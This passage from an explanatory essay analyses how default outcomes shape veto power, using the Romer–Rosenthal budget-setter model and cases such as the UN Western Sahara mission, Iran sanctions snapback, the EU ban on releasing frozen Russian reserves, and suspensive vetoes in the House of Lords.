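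New permanent members could avoid this by forgoing the veto. In 2005 the four countries offered to do so until a review 15 years later. Harish now says that all permanent members should have the veto for as long as it exists, and he rejects a "second class" of seats without it. He has a fair point about equality, since no principle explains why France should have a veto and India should not. But equal vetoes would give a few more governments the privilege and a reason to defend it.

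Adding seats without vetoes would leave the five permanent members as free to block drafts as they are now. Requiring two permanent members to vote against a draft to block it would change much more, since only one did so in 16 of the 20 vetoes since May 2022. Some of those 16 drafts might still have been blocked, because China often abstained when it knew that Russia's veto was enough. The United States would have to ratify the change, and it would have needed a second permanent member's vote to protect Israel, which it did not get on any of the eight occasions.

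## How the default decides what a veto protects

A veto in the Security Council blocks a decision, and the default, whatever happens without that decision, takes effect. Often the default is that things stay as they are. But if a law, a budget or a peacekeeping mission has an expiry date, vetoing its renewal can end it, even when the member casting the veto wanted it to continue. Whoever sets the default can therefore make the same veto valuable or nearly worthless.

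### Accepting a budget for fear of having none

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public official who wants the largest possible budget and puts a proposal to the voters, who can accept or refuse it but cannot amend it. If they refuse, spending goes to a fixed fallback level, called the reversion point.

Suppose the deciding voter's ideal school budget is 5, and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If refusing a proposal means a budget of 0, she will accept anything up to 10, which is as far from her ideal as 0 is. If refusal means a budget of 4, she will accept at most 6. For any fallback budget r below 5, her limit is 10 − r.

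| Budget if voters refuse | Budget the official can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 |

The lowest fallback produces the highest budget. With a fallback of 0, the voter gains nothing from her power to refuse, because a budget of 10 is exactly as bad for her as having no schools. With a fallback of 7, she would vote for a cut to 5, but the official never proposes one. If she could amend the proposal, she would get 5 in every row.

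The same reasoning applies to a president or a government that can veto a proposal but not rewrite it. The veto protects its holder only from outcomes worse than the default, just as a Pareto constraint on an AI protects people only from falling below the baseline.

Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the analysis to officials who are unsure who will turn out, and to officials who can call several elections. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the deciding voter's ideal is equally likely to be 4 or 6. A proposal of 8 is certain to pass, while a proposal of 12 passes half the time, so an official with one election should ask for 8. An official with two can ask for 12 first and then for 8 if that fails, which yields 10 on average. This works only if voters treat each election as the last, because a voter with an ideal of 6 who expects a second election will refuse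 12 and wait for 8.

Before 1987, Oregon school districts whose voters refused a levy often had very little or no money to fall back on. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let them spend at least as many dollars as the year before. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. The evidence covers only one state over a few years, but it is consistent with the model.

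A fallback at last year's level can also keep the budget above what the deciding voter wants. Suppose the voter wants 5 and last year's budget was 4. The official can get 6 this year, which then becomes the fallback, and the budget stays there. Inflation can have the opposite effect by eroding the fallback. Oregon guaranteed a fixed number of dollars, which at 4% annual inflation would buy about a third less after ten years. The old threat would slowly return in a district that kept refusing new levies.

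### Decisions that last until somebody ends them

In the Security Council, the default depends on the wording of the existing resolution. If a resolution has no end date, it stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any permanent member can veto that vote. The international lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

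The Council imposed sweeping trade sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Later in the decade France and Russia wanted to relax them, but the United States and Britain could keep them in place by withholding consent. The Council lifted them only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion overthrew the Iraqi government. A member therefore has good reason to hesitate before voting for open-ended sanctions in an emergency, because it cannot count on ending them afterward.

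If sanctions have an expiry date, they can end without a vote, so no permanent member can use its veto to keep them in place. In May 2000 the UN Security Council imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea. The two countries made peace that December, and the embargo lapsed the following May.

Expiry also changes who has more bargaining power. Take the three veto players from the earlier pension example, whose favourite points are 2, 5 and 8. A law at 4 lies in the gridlock interval, so it stays at 4 if it has no end date. If it expires and the default is no pension (0), the result will be 2 when the player at 2 writes the new law, as in that example. The player at 8 accepts a less generous pension than the old law gave, even though she wanted a more generous one, because she has the most to lose if the law lapses.

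### How a veto closed a peacekeeping mission

Western Sahara is a former Spanish colony that Morocco mostly controls and the Polisario Front wants to make independent. In 1991 the UN sent a mission to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum, which never took place because the two sides could not agree on who was entitled to vote. The mission's authorisation had an expiry date, so the Security Council had to keep renewing it. Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2025) describes the United States as the "penholder", the member that drafts the Council's texts on the subject. The 2025 US draft renewed the mission for a year and took Morocco's autonomy plan as the basis for talks. Russia abstained rather than veto it, and the draft passed.

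In 2026 the United States asked for more in a new draft, which would have called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the only feasible solution" and replaced the mission with a political one that no longer prepared for a referendum. On 30 October, one day before the mission's authorisation ran out, the draft received 11 votes (Xinhua, *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara*, 2026), but Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft, a plain renewal, then fell six votes short.

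| Outcome | End of the peacekeeping mission | Council's position on sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| American draft passes | 30 April 2027 | Autonomy under Morocco is the only feasible solution |
| Russian draft passes | 31 October 2027, unless renewed | No change |
| Neither passes | 31 October 2026 | No change |

The mission therefore closed six months earlier than it would have under the American draft and at least a year earlier than under the Russian one. Russia's delegate spoke of "a life-saving veto, so to speak", according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026). The veto kept the Council from ruling out independence, but it could not extend the mission. Lederer reports that Russia blamed the mission's end on the members who had not supported its renewal.

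In the simplest version of Romer and Rosenthal's model, no proposal fails, because the proposer knows exactly how much the other side will accept. The Americans may have misjudged Russia, which had reluctantly accepted a milder text the year before. Or they may not have minded the default very much, and a proposer who can accept the default loses little by asking for too much. They voted against the plain renewal, and their delegate called the status quo unacceptable.

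Closing the mission meant sending home about 160 military observers and shutting some 13 sites, according to Associated Press' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026). The last 30 observers east of the sand wall that Morocco built across the territory left on 1 December. The North Africa Post's *UN completes MINURSO withdrawal from east of the Sahara berm* (2026) adds that the UN aimed to finish closing the mission by the end of January 2027. The UN's envoy is still trying to mediate, although Morocco's royal palace says the political process is suspended and the Council should drop the conflict from its agenda.

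Morocco welcomed the mission's end. The Polisario Front and its ally Algeria regretted it, although the Polisario had thanked Russia for the veto. The ceasefire that the mission supervised had collapsed in 2020, but the mission still provided outside observers. The North Africa Post, whose coverage favours Morocco, considers their loss a setback for the Polisario. Morocco already holds most of the land, so it needs a Council decision less, much as the states building autonomous weapons had less need of a treaty.

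### Turning the question round on Iran

A group can also choose the default so that a veto produces the result it wants. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions without risking a Russian or Chinese veto.

Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, therefore reversed the default. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution *continuing* the relief. If it adopted none, the old sanctions would return automatically, which diplomats called the "snapback".

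Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but no agreement followed. On 19 September, South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, called a vote on the draft to continue the relief. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months also won only four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

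Nine members opposed continuing the relief, which is exactly the number of votes that an ordinary resolution needs. Suppose the Council had instead voted on whether to restore the sanctions, and every member had kept to the same view:

| Question before the Council | Votes in favour | Permanent members against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall the relief continue? | 4 | Britain, France, United States | Fails, so the sanctions return |
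| Shall the sanctions return? | 9 | China, Russia | Fails, so the relief continues |

The same members with the same opinions would have rejected both proposals, so the wording of the question in 2015 determined the result in 2025. The procedure gave a few governments a great deal of power, because one party could start the process and one permanent member that agreed could then ensure that the sanctions relief ended. The restored sanctions have no expiry date, so Britain, France and the United States each now hold a reverse veto over lifting them.

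The procedure also expired on 18 October 2025. This gave Iran a reason to delay and the Europeans a reason to act before then, whether or not further talks might have worked.

States can also disagree about who may start such a procedure. The United States tried to start it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly every other Council member refused to recognise the attempt. In 2025 Russia and China said the European complaint was invalid because the Europeans had not kept to the deal themselves. Neither country accepts that the sanctions are back in force.

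That dispute came back to the Council on 17 September 2026, when China and Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions on Iran. Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026). The veto ended the panel, which needed renewal, but the ban on uranium enrichment, the arms embargo and the asset freezes did not need renewal and stayed in place for the states that recognise them. Russia had ended the North Korea panel the same way in 2024. A permanent member that cannot get sanctions lifted can still make breaches harder to find by vetoing the renewal of the panel that monitors them. Global Issues reports that the European Union's representative argued in the General Assembly debate on the veto that the need for such a panel had only grown.

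### The Russian reserves in the European Union

The European Union changed a default in December 2025. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze around €210 billion that belonged to Russia's central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze was part of the EU's sanctions, which all 27 member states had to renew every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing. Hungary's government, the most likely to refuse, could use that possibility in negotiations on other subjects.

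EU leaders were also considering a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen money, which would have been poor backing if one government could release it within six months. On 12 December the Council of the EU adopted a separate ban on transferring the money back to Russia, with no fixed end date. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers serious economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted in favour but declared that their votes did not commit them to any use of the money. A week later the leaders decided to fund Ukraine by jointly borrowing €90 billion instead.

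| | Before 12 December 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| If member states decide nothing | The freeze ends within six months | The freeze continues |
| States needed to keep the money frozen | All 27 | 13, or four with more than 35% of the population |
| States needed to release it | 1 | 15, with at least 65% of the population |

A release now also needs a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Hungary could previously end the freeze alone, but now it needs the support of at least 14 other member states.

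The main legal objection is to the use of Article 122. Foreign-policy sanctions require unanimity, and critics say that the Council cannot avoid this by calling a sanction an economic measure. The EU's courts consider a measure's aim and content when judging whether it has the right legal basis. Critics add that emergency powers are a poor fit for an open-ended ban on moving money the EU had already held for almost four years, and that Article 122 gives the European Parliament no vote. Supporters answer that returning such a large sum to Russia would help it continue a war and other hostile acts that seriously damage the EU's economy.

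The economic danger was real, so the supporters' argument cannot be dismissed as a pretext. But almost any important sanction affects the economy. If an economic effect were enough to avoid the unanimity rule, that rule would protect a member state only until a majority found a different article to use. The Council did not extend the argument to the other sanctions on Russia, which still needed unanimous renewal every six months.

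### Deadlines and fallback budgets

An expiry date gives bargaining power at every renewal to whoever would least mind a lapse. In March 2025, for example, Hungary agreed to extend the EU's sanctions on more than 2,000 people and organisations only after the other states removed several names from the list.

Each renewal also carries a risk of brinkmanship. Both sides may want the measure to continue but hold out until the last night, each expecting the other to give in. Suppose this ends a measure once in 100 renewals. If members renew it every six months, it still has an 18% chance of lapsing by accident within ten years. Renewing it every two years lowers the chance to about 5%, but a member that regrets the measure must then put up with it for longer.

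A resolution could soften the deadline by letting a measure continue for a short time if talks fail. A clause extending the Western Sahara mission by three months would have let Russia reject the American text without closing the mission the next day. But if the clause could be used repeatedly, it would become a reverse veto, and members who distrusted the mission might refuse to authorise it at all.

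Governments also have to choose what happens by default when no budget is agreed. In the United States, much of the government loses its authority to spend if Congress and the president don't agree in time, and many federal offices closed for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. This default favors the side that can better tolerate closed offices, while federal employees and people waiting for services bear much of the harm.

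Spain's constitution instead extends the old budget automatically. Its government ran on the 2023 budget throughout 2024 and 2025 because it could not get a new one through parliament. This protected public services from a stand-off, but it also removed much of the pressure to agree and let the government keep governing without a majority for its spending plans. People who liked the 2023 budget benefited from the rule, while those with newer needs had to wait or rely on special measures.

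A fallback slightly below last year's budget would keep some of that pressure. If refusal means 90% of last year's spending, and last year's budget was 5, the fallback is 4.5 and the official can get the voter whose ideal is 5 to accept 5.5. The next year, the fallback is 90% of 5.5, or 4.95, so the official can get no more than 5.05. The budget stays fairly close to what the voter wants, and she never has to choose between overspending and closing the schools. But real budgets have many parts, and a uniform 10% cut that does no harm to a road programme may be disastrous for a small clinic.

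### Vetoes that delay and vetoes that others can override

A suspensive veto can delay a decision but not block it permanently. Britain's House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, could block laws outright until 1911. Since then the elected House of Commons has been able to pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay, originally about two years and now about one. The Lords can delay bills on taxes and spending for only a month. They keep a full veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, where a majority in the Commons would be voting to postpone its own election.

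Being able to delay bills gives the Lords some bargaining power, but much less than an absolute veto would. Suppose a bill is worth 100 to the government and a year's wait would reduce that value by 10. The government will make concessions worth up to 10 to avoid the wait, whereas with an absolute veto the Lords could extract concessions worth almost 100. The Lords' bargaining power grows as an election approaches. If there is an even chance that the government will lose office before the year is up, and its successor would drop the bill, waiting reduces the bill's expected value to the government by 55.

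Some decisions cannot wait. A bill to give Ireland its own parliament reached the Commons in 1912, and the Lords rejected it twice. By the time it became law in September 1914, unionists and nationalists had both raised armed militias, and the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended the law at once, and it never took effect. Ireland might have been just as divided without the delay, but the delay gave opponents of compromise two years to organise.

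A suspensive veto can only delay a decision, so its holder cannot use it to block limits on the veto indefinitely. In 1949 the Commons used the 1911 procedure to shorten the Lords' delay from two years to one, against the Lords' wishes. No majority of UN members can weaken a permanent member's veto without that member's consent.

An overridable veto gives power to the person whose vote completes the override. Suppose the default budget is 0 and a president's ideal is 3, so the president will accept up to 6. If the legislator whose vote would complete the override has an ideal of 4, that legislator will accept up to 8, and the legislature can pass 8 over the president's veto. If the legislator's ideal is 2, an override can pass at most 4, so a legislature that wants a large budget will do better with 6, which the president will accept. Such a legislature can always pass the higher of the two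 limits.

Between 1789 and 2024, the US Congress overrode only about 7% of the presidential vetoes it had a chance to override. This figure understates the effect of the override power, since a president who expects to be overridden may sign the bill instead. But only a large majority can override a veto, so a minority of slightly more than a third in either chamber can block a law if the president is on its side. A smaller minority may get no protection.

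A few American states, including Kentucky and Indiana, let a majority of all the members of each chamber override the governor's veto. A veto there mainly forces legislators to vote again in public, after reading the governor's objections. That may stop a careless bill, but it does little to protect a minority whom the majority means to harm.
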